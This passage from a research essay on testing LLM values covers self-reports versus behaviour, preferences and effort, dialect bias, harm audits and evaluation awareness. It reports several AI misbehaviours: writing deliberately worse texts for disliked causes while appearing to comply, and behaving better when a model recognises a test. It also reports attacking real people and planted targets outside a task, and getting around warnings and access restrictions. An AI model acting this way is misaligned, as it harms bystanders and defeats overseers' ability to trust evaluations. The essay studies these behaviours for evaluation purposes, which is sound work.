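*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap using scenarios based closely on the questionnaire items. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most chose the impulsive option more than half the time. These figures have different units, as do those in Andric's comparison of self-reported and chosen altruism. The stronger evidence is that self-reports often failed to predict which models behaved more impulsively.

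However, models can learn to describe a disposition accurately. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models fine-tuned to take risks called themselves "risk-seeking". In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tracked this kind of learning over time. They trained a model to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with randomly generated preferences. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care more about a washing machine's noise than its price. The training data contained only the choices, with no descriptions of the preferences.

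The model learned to make the intended choices before it learned to report its preferences accurately. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but the preferences it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those its choices implied. Later, these correlations reached 0.92 and 0.83. Atkinson and colleagues also asked whether the reports were grounded, meaning that the process behind the choices also caused the reports. In 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, the internal components that mattered for choosing and for reporting overlapped more in the models that reported accurately (a similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the others).

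This is good evidence that a report can come from the disposition it describes, at least in a narrow setting. But the model was reporting what a character would prefer, so it may have learned facts about Gregor Samsa without acquiring preferences of its own. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a related concern about experiments where models predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the task did not require access to internal states.

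The successes and failures may be compatible. Atkinson and colleagues trained one simple rule for each character, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates of behaviour across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that there may be no single internal state that represents such a rate. When they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the kinds of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour.

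A model can accurately report a tendency without endorsing it. A smoker can say exactly how much they smoke and still wish they didn't. Similarly, a model could correctly report that it favours male candidates and reject this as unfair. A tester should therefore report separately what the model does, what it says it does and what it endorses.

### A stricter test of endorsement

These findings suggest a more demanding procedure, illustrated here with the list that pairs "wedding" with "Julia":

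1. **Remove the attribution.** In a new conversation, show the model the stereotyped list, a balanced list and a reversed one, without saying who wrote them. Ask which it would accept for a stated purpose, such as examples in a textbook.
2. **Ask for reasons, then test them.** If the model rejects the stereotyped list because names say nothing about careers, add that this Julia plans weddings and this Ben manages an office. A model that relied on its stated reason should now accept the pairing.
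3. **Offer a revision.** Ask whether the model would keep or change each list, and make both answers equally acceptable. Include the balanced list to measure how often it makes changes just because someone offered.
4. **Check later choices without the cue.** Give the model a task that mentions neither bias nor the lists, such as assigning workshops to two colleagues.

None of the studies above combined these steps, so the procedure and the interpretation of its results are inferences. Direct evidence supports removing labels and offering equally desirable answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that people, too, confidently give reasons that did not cause their choices, so a model's stated reasons need testing.

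The last step needs to be run both in the same conversation and in a new one, because a conversation does not normally change a model's parameters. In the same conversation, the model's earlier statement that the stereotyped list was unfair may work like an instruction. A new conversation removes that statement. Suppose a model gives Julia the wedding workshop in 65% of trials before any discussion, 50% after rejecting the stereotype in the same conversation, and 65% in a new one. The rejection would have affected its choices only within that conversation. If the figure were 50% even without any discussion, the model's choices would already match the principle it accepts. The tester would then need to check whether they still match when following the principle means giving up something else.

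## Do measured associations and preferences shape what a model does?

A model's preferences predict the advice it gives and the tasks it picks, but they have little measurable effect on how well it does the tasks a user assigns. Some associations have a larger effect. Many recent models rate a writer as less employable when the text is in African American English, even though the same models rate people with Black-sounding names as more employable.

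### Why the two tests need separate conversations

Suppose a tester asks a model which of two charities it prefers and then asks where to donate. If both questions are in the same conversation, the model may base its second answer on the first, as in the prompt where Bai and colleagues combined a word list with a decision. If the questions are in separate conversations, any agreement between the answers must come from the model's parameters or from something the two prompts share.

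If two prompts both ask, in effect, which charity is better, the model needs only one opinion to answer both. A stronger test gives the model an unrelated task, such as answering questions about a passage, and mentions that correct answers will earn money for a particular charity. Knowing which charity will benefit doesn't help the model understand the passage, so if its accuracy is higher for charities it prefers, the preference is affecting its performance on a task that doesn't involve judging charities.

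### Preferences between charities

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, ran both kinds of test at the UK AI Security Institute. They used five models from two unnamed companies, and 72 organisations a user might donate to. Each model chose between the organisations in all 2,556 pairs, five times per pair, and also ranked 36 of the organisations. The two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

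They then tested conduct in separate queries.

| What the model had to do | Relationship with its preferences |
|---|---|
| Advise a user which of two organisations to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Divide a $100,000 donation among 36 organisations | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Give advice on pairs, with refusals counted | More refusals for less-preferred organisations (0.57 to 0.83) |
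| Answer yes-or-no questions about a passage to win money for an organisation | Slightly more accurate for preferred organisations in two models, slightly less in one, no relationship in two |
| Complete tasks that require tools, such as web research and hacking challenges, to benefit an organisation | No significant difference in any model |

The first result adds little independent evidence, even though it looks like the strongest. The advice on pairs agreed with the models' preferences more closely than the two measures of preference agreed with each other. This is partly because the advice and the preferences both came from choices between pairs, and agreement was lower when the models divided a lump sum. But we would also expect close agreement if the models treated "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" as nearly the same question. Slama and colleagues made this more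 likely by including a line in the prompt that called the decision subjective. They added it to reduce refusals, and they acknowledge that it may have given the models implicit permission to use their own preferences.

Even if a model's ranking of charities reflected only how warmly people write about each one, it would affect where a user donates just as much as a ranking based on a value the model holds.

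The refusals are less like a repeat of the preference question, because refusing does not rank anything. However, some organisations may be more controversial, and a model that avoids controversy could both rank them low and refuse to discuss them. The reasons the models gave fit this explanation. In three of the five models, appeals to neutrality made up 27–30% of refusals for the least-preferred quarter of organisations, compared with 1–2% for the most-preferred quarter.

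The reading questions are the better test, and the effects there were tiny. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least-preferred organisations to 89.5% for its most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.64 with its preferences, but this is a rank correlation, which measures how consistently accuracy rose with preference, not by how much.

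The tasks with tools provide only weak evidence that preferences have no effect. Each model attempted 53 research tasks and 16 hacking challenges five times for each of its five favourite and five least favourite organisations. If every attempt were independent and had a 50% chance of success, the standard error of the difference in success rate between the two groups would be about 2 percentage points for research and 3.5 for hacking. An effect as small as the one on reading accuracy would be too small to detect.

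### Working for a preferred outcome

A model has limited room to improve its accuracy on a reading test by trying harder. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman used tasks where a model can always do somewhat better: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. They tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini.

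The researchers first fitted utilities to each model's choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 people in Kenya or saving one person in Russia. Each model then entered a writing contest in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. One prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and a matching prompt offered one from the bottom third. Three other models compared the two texts in both orders, without knowing which outcomes had been offered. The table shows this comparison and three others that used the same tasks and judges.

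| Difference between the prompts | Text counted as the winner | Win rate, ties excluded (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome or a dispreferred one | Preferred outcome | 51.2% (48.7% to 53.6%) |
| A plea for maximum effort or none | Plea for effort | 76.8% (71.8% to 81.8%) |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% (57.1% to 65.7%) |
| A harmful outcome or no stated outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% (35.7% to 45.3%) |

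Urging effort improved performance on all four tasks, and the improvement was statistically significant in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Preferred outcomes produced no significant improvement in any combination. The interval for preferred outcomes is narrow enough to rule out an average effect close to that of urging effort.

Harmful outcomes lowered quality most in grant abstracts, where the text written for a harmful cause won only 29.9% of the time. The result for incident reports was compatible with no effect. Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals before making this comparison, so the models were writing worse texts while appearing to comply.

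A larger difference in utility did not reliably lead to a larger difference in quality, although the 10% of pairs with the largest utility gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%. Ackerman attributes this to the political policies among the outcomes, where models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked low, much as they did for harmful causes. If so, some of these rankings may affect how well a model writes for an outcome it opposes.

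### Were the models already doing their best?

The same models wrote better texts in response to the plea for effort. This largely answers the objection that quality was already as high as it could go because developers train assistants to give good answers whatever the stakes. Zhou and Ackerman also compared preferred outcomes with the ordinary prompt that the plea had beaten. Preferred outcomes won 48.6% of the time, so they did not improve on that baseline, although it left plenty of room for improvement.

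A related possibility, which is harder to rule out, is that training may have made the quality of a model's work depend on what the user asks for and very little on what the work will achieve. The null result would then be real, but it would be better evidence about how post-training separates effort from preference than about whether the preference exists. The study included only post-trained models, so it can't show whether this separation existed before post-training.

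Another objection is that the scenario is unrealistic, since a model may doubt that anyone will save 60 giraffes because of an essay. Zhou and Ackerman can reply that harmful outcomes did change the writing in a similar contest prompt. Ackerman adds that the models rarely expressed suspicion when they wrote out their reasoning. The change in the writing shows that the models took the stated outcome into account, but not that they believed in it. A model trained to avoid helping with harmful projects could react to any mention of one. The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the topic, which may have encouraged them to ignore an outcome they had no reason to object to.

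In three of the four sets of outcomes, the preferred outcome often involved saving many more lives than the other, and the fitted utilities almost always rose with the number saved. If a model's failure to write better proved that its ranking is not a value, it would also prove that these models don't value saving a thousand people over saving one. More plausibly, effort on an assigned task is an insensitive measure of what a model values.

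### Choosing a task and trying harder at it

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Zhou and Ackerman's. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of a wide range of tasks. In separate sessions, the models chose between pairs of tasks on the understanding that they would then do the one they chose. When a model chose the same task both times it was offered a pair, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average than the other.

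The ratings also correlated with the overall quality of the models' answers, which another language model judged. The correlation was 0.33 for ratings given before a task. It was 0.41 for ratings given afterwards, but by then the model could see its own answer.

The quality result doesn't show that motivation made the models try harder, because it compared different tasks. One task was to count from one to a billion. A model can rate this low because it is tedious and do it badly because it is nearly impossible. The ratings depended partly on how capable the models said they were, so the ratings may predict success. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

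In another experiment, Nahum and colleagues kept the task the same and added a sentence before it, such as a promise of $1,000 for success. The results are closer to Zhou and Ackerman's. Sentences like this reliably raised the models' reported motivation, but their effects on effort and quality varied between models and were often not significant. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference did lower quality, but that sentence also included the words "no point in trying hard", so the model may simply have been following an instruction.

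The evidence that preferences affect the choice of task is stronger. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, then do the one they picked. Some jobs were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative jobs that required the same amount of output, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, so training does not obviously explain the difference. But a model has more chances to make a mistake in a long list of conversions than in a long list of metaphors, so a concern for accuracy could produce the same choices as a dislike of tedium.

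### Judgements triggered by a dialect

In the studies above, models had measurable preferences that often did not affect their work. Research on dialect, by contrast, has found an influence on models' judgements that does not match their explicit statements.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speaker. A model received a tweet in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy", or its equivalent in Standard American English, and had to predict what the writer was like. The prompts never mentioned race. One set contained 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, and another had unrelated tweets in each dialect.

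The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid". When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues compared the adjectives from GPT-3.5 with those from GPT-3, an earlier model trained without human feedback, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, the score for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while the score for speakers of the dialect barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The two models may also differ in ways other than training with human feedback.

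The dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the tweet was the only evidence, the models chose to convict 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for Standard American English. For a defendant who had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. These results show that the association can change a decision when the model has little other evidence. They do not estimate the effect in a real trial, where a court would have more evidence than a tweet.

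A general bias against dialects, or against text with errors, could produce the same pattern. Hofmann and colleagues tested these explanations with other dialects, including Appalachian English, and with text containing random errors. They concluded that neither was adequate.

### What later models do

All of those models are now old, but the effect has persisted in newer ones. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on yes-or-no questions about short texts that had the same content in both dialects. The table gives the average difference between dialects in the share of "yes" answers.

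| Question | African American English minus Standard American English | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 percentage points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15 | 19 of 19 |

The question about tone is the least informative, because a model could answer it from knowing what employers consider professional. The answers about intelligence are harder to defend because the content was identical. Törnberg compared only these two varieties of English, so some of the penalty could apply to any informal writing.

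The same 19 models judged short biographies that differed only in a person's name. Every model rated people with Black-sounding names as more hireable than those with White-sounding names, by an average of 3 percentage points. Törnberg suggests that training has corrected the bias that auditors can most easily find, by comparing names such as "Lakisha" and "Emily", but has left bias about dialect largely uncorrected. The correction seems narrow even for names, since 18 of the models rated people with Black-sounding names as less self-disciplined.

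A larger audit of hiring decisions supports the part about names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of identical applications for real job postings. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, advanced applicants with White-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often. Every later model showed no significant gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favour of Black-sounding names. An auditor who tested only names could conclude that the racial bias in GPT-3.5 had disappeared from later models.

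The dialect penalty may be worse when a model compares candidates directly, as it does when an employer asks it to rank applicants. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size of the dialect penalty was 52% larger when it saw both dialect versions of a tweet together than when it rated them separately.

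Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often increased the bias in side-by-side comparisons. They present this as contrary to the earlier finding that models suppress bias when race is explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues had asked about African Americans as people, while a label such as "African-American Vernacular English" describes a way of writing. A model could have learned to avoid negative statements about African Americans without learning to treat their dialect as equal.

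### Influence without a value, and a value without influence

The dialect results show that an association can alter important judgements without being part of a consistent preference about people. Names and dialect moved the same models' judgements in opposite directions, whereas a general preference for White applicants should have produced the same penalty for both. If a value requires endorsement, the dialect penalty is not a value, because the models' direct statements contradict it. A dispositional account could treat it as a narrow tendency to look down on one way of writing, which is still far from a general view about race.

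Conversely, a model could prefer one charity and still answer reading questions equally well for all of them. A surgeon may similarly care more about one patient than another but operate equally well on both, because the surgeon also values treating patients equally. Measuring the quality of the stitches would not reveal which patient the surgeon cares about more. By definition, a preference has to guide some choices to count as a value, but it could affect a model's advice or choice of tasks without affecting its effort.

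Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effects they found. Helpfulness training may suppress preferences that would otherwise affect a model's work, or the preferences may be learned associations that were never strong enough to affect it. They suggest testing models with different amounts of helpfulness training. If this training suppresses the preferences, the gap in accuracy between preferred and dispreferred charities should be larger in models that have had less training. If the preferences are only weak associations, the gap should stay small regardless of the amount of training.

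## What should an alignment evaluation conclude from each pattern of results?

A model that rates applicants lower for writing in African American English should not screen job applications, even if only an association causes the lower ratings. The cause matters only for predicting how the model will treat the same people in a different task. Claiming that a model holds a value takes much more evidence than withdrawing it from one use.

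### Harm audits and forecasts of conduct

In a harm audit, testers check whether a model's outputs treat people badly in a particular use. They write inputs that differ only in the group a person belongs to, decide in advance how large a difference in the outputs is acceptable, and compare them. A model can fail because of an association alone. For example, an employer who relied on the models in Törnberg's dialect study would harm applicants even if every model held equal treatment as a value. But failing an audit for hiring is weak evidence about how the same models would treat the same people in another use, such as medical translation.

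Predicting how a model will behave in untested situations requires evidence of a disposition that generalises. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that look for such evidence. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, worked as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, and the researchers looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. Sabotage in a simulation harms nobody, so it matters because of what it may predict about a model's behaviour in a real laboratory.

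Evaluators can make two kinds of error. If they warn about what is only a word association, a developer may train the model to balance word lists, which could leave its hiring advice unchanged. People may also take the next warning less seriously. If evaluators dismiss a real disposition as noise, every copy of the released model will have it and may repeat the same unfair decision.

The second error is often much worse, so there is reason to keep testing even when a disposition is unlikely. Suppose a worrying result has a 2% chance of reflecting a real disposition, and missing that disposition would be 500 times as bad as spending the resources on a follow-up test. The expected loss from ignoring the result is then 0.02 × 500, or ten times the loss from running the test. A follow-up that would probably detect the disposition is clearly worthwhile, but a 2% chance doesn't justify announcing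 that the model has it.

### Five patterns of results

The table combines evidence about consistency, endorsement and conduct. A model "disavows" a preference if it rejects it when asked. The conclusions are inferences, not an established standard.

| Pattern | Conclusion supported | Conclusion not supported | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association alone | The model links two concepts in this task | The model favours or dislikes the group | Replace the label with a clearer one, then audit a realistic use |
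| Consistent but disavowed | The model's choices follow a stable pattern that it rejects when asked | The model has a hidden value, or its denial settles the matter | Give it an unrelated task that the preference could affect |
| Endorsed but without effect on conduct | The model can state the principle and assents to it | The principle will guide the model in new situations | Use tasks where following the principle has a cost, and check that they could detect an effect |
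| Disavowed but effective | The preference affects conduct in this use, and the model's denial is no safeguard | The model has the same preference everywhere | Find out which other situations produce the effect |
| Consistent, endorsed and effective | The model will probably act similarly in similar situations | It will do so in very different situations, or under pressure | Try unfamiliar situations in which other goals conflict with the value |

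A tester has to name the disposition before using the table, because one set of results can fit two rows. If a model says it treats men and women equally but recommends men for better jobs, its preference for men is disavowed but effective, while its commitment to equality is endorsed but doesn't control its conduct.

A security incident in July 2026 comes close to the "disavowed but effective" pattern. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that compromises software the targets rely on) against real people who had no part in the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

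The model's answers to direct questions were therefore no safeguard. But the results don't show that it wanted to harm anyone, because it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of a simulation. An evaluator could reasonably forecast more attacks in similar evaluations without concluding that the model generally values harming people.

### A model that ranks lives by nationality

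Suppose a model must choose between saving ten people in Pakistan and ten in the United States, and it chooses Pakistan in 80% of trials, with the order of the options balanced. Mazeika and colleagues inferred rankings of this kind from forced choices. By itself, the 80% result is evidence only of an association.

The tester first checks what the association is about. The name "United States" may suggest wealth, and the model may favour whichever group seems to need more help. If the preference disappears once the prompt states that both groups have the same income and medical care, the model was probably responding to perceived need. If the preference survives this change and others, such as naming cities instead of countries, the model's choices are consistent.

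The tester can then make the groups different sizes. If the model saves 11 Americans over 10 Pakistanis, nationality was only breaking ties. If it switches to the Americans only when there are more than 15, its choices treat one Pakistani life as worth about 1.5 American lives.

When the tester asks about this ranking, the model will probably reject it and say that all lives count equally. If it does, an evaluator can report that the model's forced choices consistently depend on nationality and that it disavows the ranking. The evidence doesn't yet show either that the model secretly values Pakistanis more or that it treats everyone equally.

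The next test examines how the model acts when it handles requests for medical evacuation under instructions that mention neither nationality nor fairness. The tester submits 1,000 requests twice, changing only the patient's nationality, and the model approves 58% of the requests for Pakistani patients and 49% for American ones. Even if the tester treats the two sets as independent samples, the margin of error for this 9-point gap is between 4 and 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The preference affects the model's decisions even though the model disavows it.

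This is enough for a harm audit. The model should not decide on evacuations, and the people responsible don't need to settle whether it holds a value before they stop using it. Predicting how the model will behave in other work requires further tests, such as whether nationality also affects its advice on asylum claims or disaster warnings.

If the approval rates had been almost equal, the model would have passed the audit for this use. Its earlier choices might then reflect an association that matters only when the options are otherwise equal. The tester should still report the margin of error, since a sample of this size could miss a gap of 2 or 3 points.

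The last row of the table applies the same standard to a favorable conclusion. To conclude that the model values lives equally, a tester needs choices that don't depend on nationality, a commitment to equality that survives fair questioning, and equal treatment in tasks like the evacuation requests. The model's statement that all lives matter equally is only part of that evidence.

### Judging answers that have no known true value

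Most people would agree that equal treatment is the right standard for the nationality ranking, but many other questions about value, such as how much a household should pay for cleaner rivers, have no agreed answer. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, propose judging models' answers to such questions with methods from stated-preference economics. Economists in this field ask people how they would vote or what they would pay for things that have no market price. They can't compare the answers with a true value, so they check whether the answers change as economic theory predicts.

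Alexander and Kling gave six models a published survey about water quality in American river basins. Each model advised a four-person household whether to vote for an improvement that would cost it a fixed yearly tax for five years. The tax ranged from $20 to $3,000, and the household's annual income was $35,000, $75,000 or $200,000. With three types of improvement, three regions and ten repetitions, there were 16,200 votes in total. The researchers defined the household's willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half the votes were "yes".

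| Test | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Fewer "yes" votes as the tax rises | At a $75,000 income and a $3,000 tax, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted "yes" every time, GPT-4o mini 87% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 8% and Claude Sonnet 5 never |
| Scope: amount of improvement | A policy that delivers everything another does, and more, is worth at least as much | One violation across all models, small enough to be noise |
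| Scope: size of region | Improving a large region is worth at least as much as improving only the home watershed inside it | Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every scored comparison; Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o together failed five of eight |
| Income | Willingness to pay does not fall as income rises | It never fell in 69 scored comparisons |

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o had mixed results on the demand test. Their votes depended on the tax when the improvement was in another watershed, but they voted "yes" at almost any tax when it was in the household's own watershed.

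Haiku's results show why repeating a question is not enough. It gave the same answer in all 600 votes of the first round, but those votes didn't show how much the improvement was worth to it. When the researchers asked for the highest tax the household should accept, its median answers were between $575 and $1,650, even though the household in that question had a higher income. Haiku's "yes" at $3,000 therefore doesn't mean it valued clean water that highly. It may have been biased towards "yes". Alexander and Kling did not swap the order of the two options, so they can't rule out an effect of order either.

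The two newest models, Sonnet 5 and Terra, passed every scorable test in the table. Some passes were easy because the tax stopped at $3,000 and many values for richer households were above that limit. At a $75,000 income, Sonnet 5's estimates averaged about four times the human values from the original survey, and Terra's about six times. A 10% rise in income raised both models' estimates by roughly 10–22%, while studies of people usually find a rise well below 10%.

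Alexander and Kling conclude that the tests can show that answers are coherent but not that they are correct. A model could pass by applying a simple rule, such as recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it for distant rivers. They made the model an adviser, which makes failures easier to interpret, since an adviser who recommends paying less for strictly more has made a mistake. But this also limits what the results can show about values, because a model can give coherent advice about a household's money without caring about rivers.

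Two of the tests also apply to the nationality example. As the number of Americans rises, the model should become more likely to save them. It should also prefer saving ten Pakistanis and five Americans to saving the ten Pakistanis alone. A model that values all lives equally would pass both tests, and so would one that always counts a Pakistani life as 1.5 American lives. The tests can rule out random answers, but to find out whether the model treats the groups equally, the tester still needs the number of Americans at which it switches to saving them.

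### When a model recognises the test

All of these tests are less informative if the model behaves differently because it knows someone is testing it. Such changes may also be getting harder to detect, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

When a model can recognize that it is being tested, evidence of endorsement suffers most, because asking whether it endorses a principle reveals what the tester wants to know. A model that has learned which answer its developer approves of can give that answer without having to act on it. A tester studying conduct can hide the relevant choice in a long task and compare the results with records of ordinary use. Those records don't provide the same check on endorsement, because a user who asks whether a model accepts a principle reveals just as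 much as a tester does.

An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), suggests that telling a model the purpose of a test matters more than telling it that it is being tested. The study examined how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for true and false descriptions. A direct question such as "Do you think lives in some countries matter more?" effectively gives the model a true description of what the tester is measuring.

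Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations than in comparable situations in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. A poor result may therefore overstate how often a model misbehaves in practice. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. These positions are compatible because a test can reveal a real failure without showing how common it is.

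In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, a task in which it could cheat. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced the share of attempts with a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. It doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line also hinted that the benchmark was about behaviour and not just about solving the task.

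Testers can't rely on a model to say that it suspects a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Developers can also look for recognition in a model's internal activity. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2 and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the conversations from an automated audit. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the model's system card (the developer's published document on its tests and risks) gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. This criticism is fair, because readers can't tell from the 43% figure whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

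A tester could measure the effect by running the same case three times, with the purpose hidden, stated truthfully and stated falsely. The purpose is hardest to hide when testing what the model endorses, but an editing task might nearly hide it. The tester could give the model a charity's draft evacuation policy that has many ordinary faults and one rule that ranks patients by nationality. If the model objects to that rule while fixing the other faults, this is better evidence that it rejects the ranking than its answer to a direct question. The model might still recognise the rule as a test, so the tester should also check whether it objects to equally unfair rules that are less well known.

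### How system cards word their claims

OpenAI and Anthropic report bias separately from alignment. For instance, the table of contents in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card lists a fairness evaluation under its own heading, separately from the forecasts of misaligned behaviour. This separation suits the two purposes, but a model's ranking of lives by nationality could be relevant to both bias and alignment and still not be tested properly under either heading.

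Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a bias benchmark with questions such as which of two organisers, aged 78 and 22, was forgetful. When the question didn't contain the answer, Mythos 5.1 correctly identified this 100% of the time, and its bias score was 0.03%. Anthropic describes the score as effectively zero but does not call the model unbiased. That caution is justified, because GPT-4 also did well on such questions and still produced stereotyped word lists.

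Mythos 5.1 was less accurate when the question did contain the answer, at 89.9%. Its bias score was −0.91%, which means it was slightly more likely to say the answer was unknown when the right answer would have confirmed a stereotype. In a harm audit, this counts as an error too, because a user who asks which person forgot the names needs the correct answer whatever that person's age.

The card's wording is weaker where its summary states that Mythos 5.1 "endorses its constitution slightly more than Mythos 5". The constitution is Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic trains the model towards those values, so we would expect it to approve of them whether or not they guide its conduct. In interviews about its circumstances, the model often noted that it might be answering positively only because of its training. "Expresses agreement with" would be more accurate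 than "endorses". Honesty is one of the constitution's main principles, yet the card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. Expressing more agreement with the constitution therefore did not guarantee more honest conduct.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the broader claim that Astra is "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence is mostly about how the models behave, which is the right kind of evidence for predicting behaviour. In one test, the models met warnings or access restrictions during professional tasks. Sol tried to get around them in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after Astra's training finished, so Astra could not have been trained on it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

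Tests in simulated workplace software also bear on whether Astra's caution is a lasting disposition. Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 18.8% of tests without written rules on when to ask for approval and in 8.0% with them. Astra's rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. Astra was careful even without the rules, as a model that valued caution would be, whereas Sol's caution depended heavily on them. However, OpenAI trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow such rules, so these tests may resemble its training more closely than the test with warnings does.

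"Better aligned" is a reasonable summary of these comparisons if it means that Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol in the situations OpenAI tested, but it would be too strong as a claim about Astra's values in general. In a difficult hacking test, Sol attacked planted targets outside its task 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions in the card that a rate of zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. Even within one kind of test, zero failures in 300 independent attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1% (3 ÷ 300, a standard approximation for the upper 95% confidence limit).

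Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates claims by how widely a disposition applies. It calls unknown, severe and "pervasive" misalignment very unlikely. For misalignment that depends on the context, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be greater than Anthropic believes. Claims about bias would benefit from the same distinction. "No gap between names in simulated hiring" is more informative to an employer than "low bias", without implying that anyone has tested the model's response to dialect.
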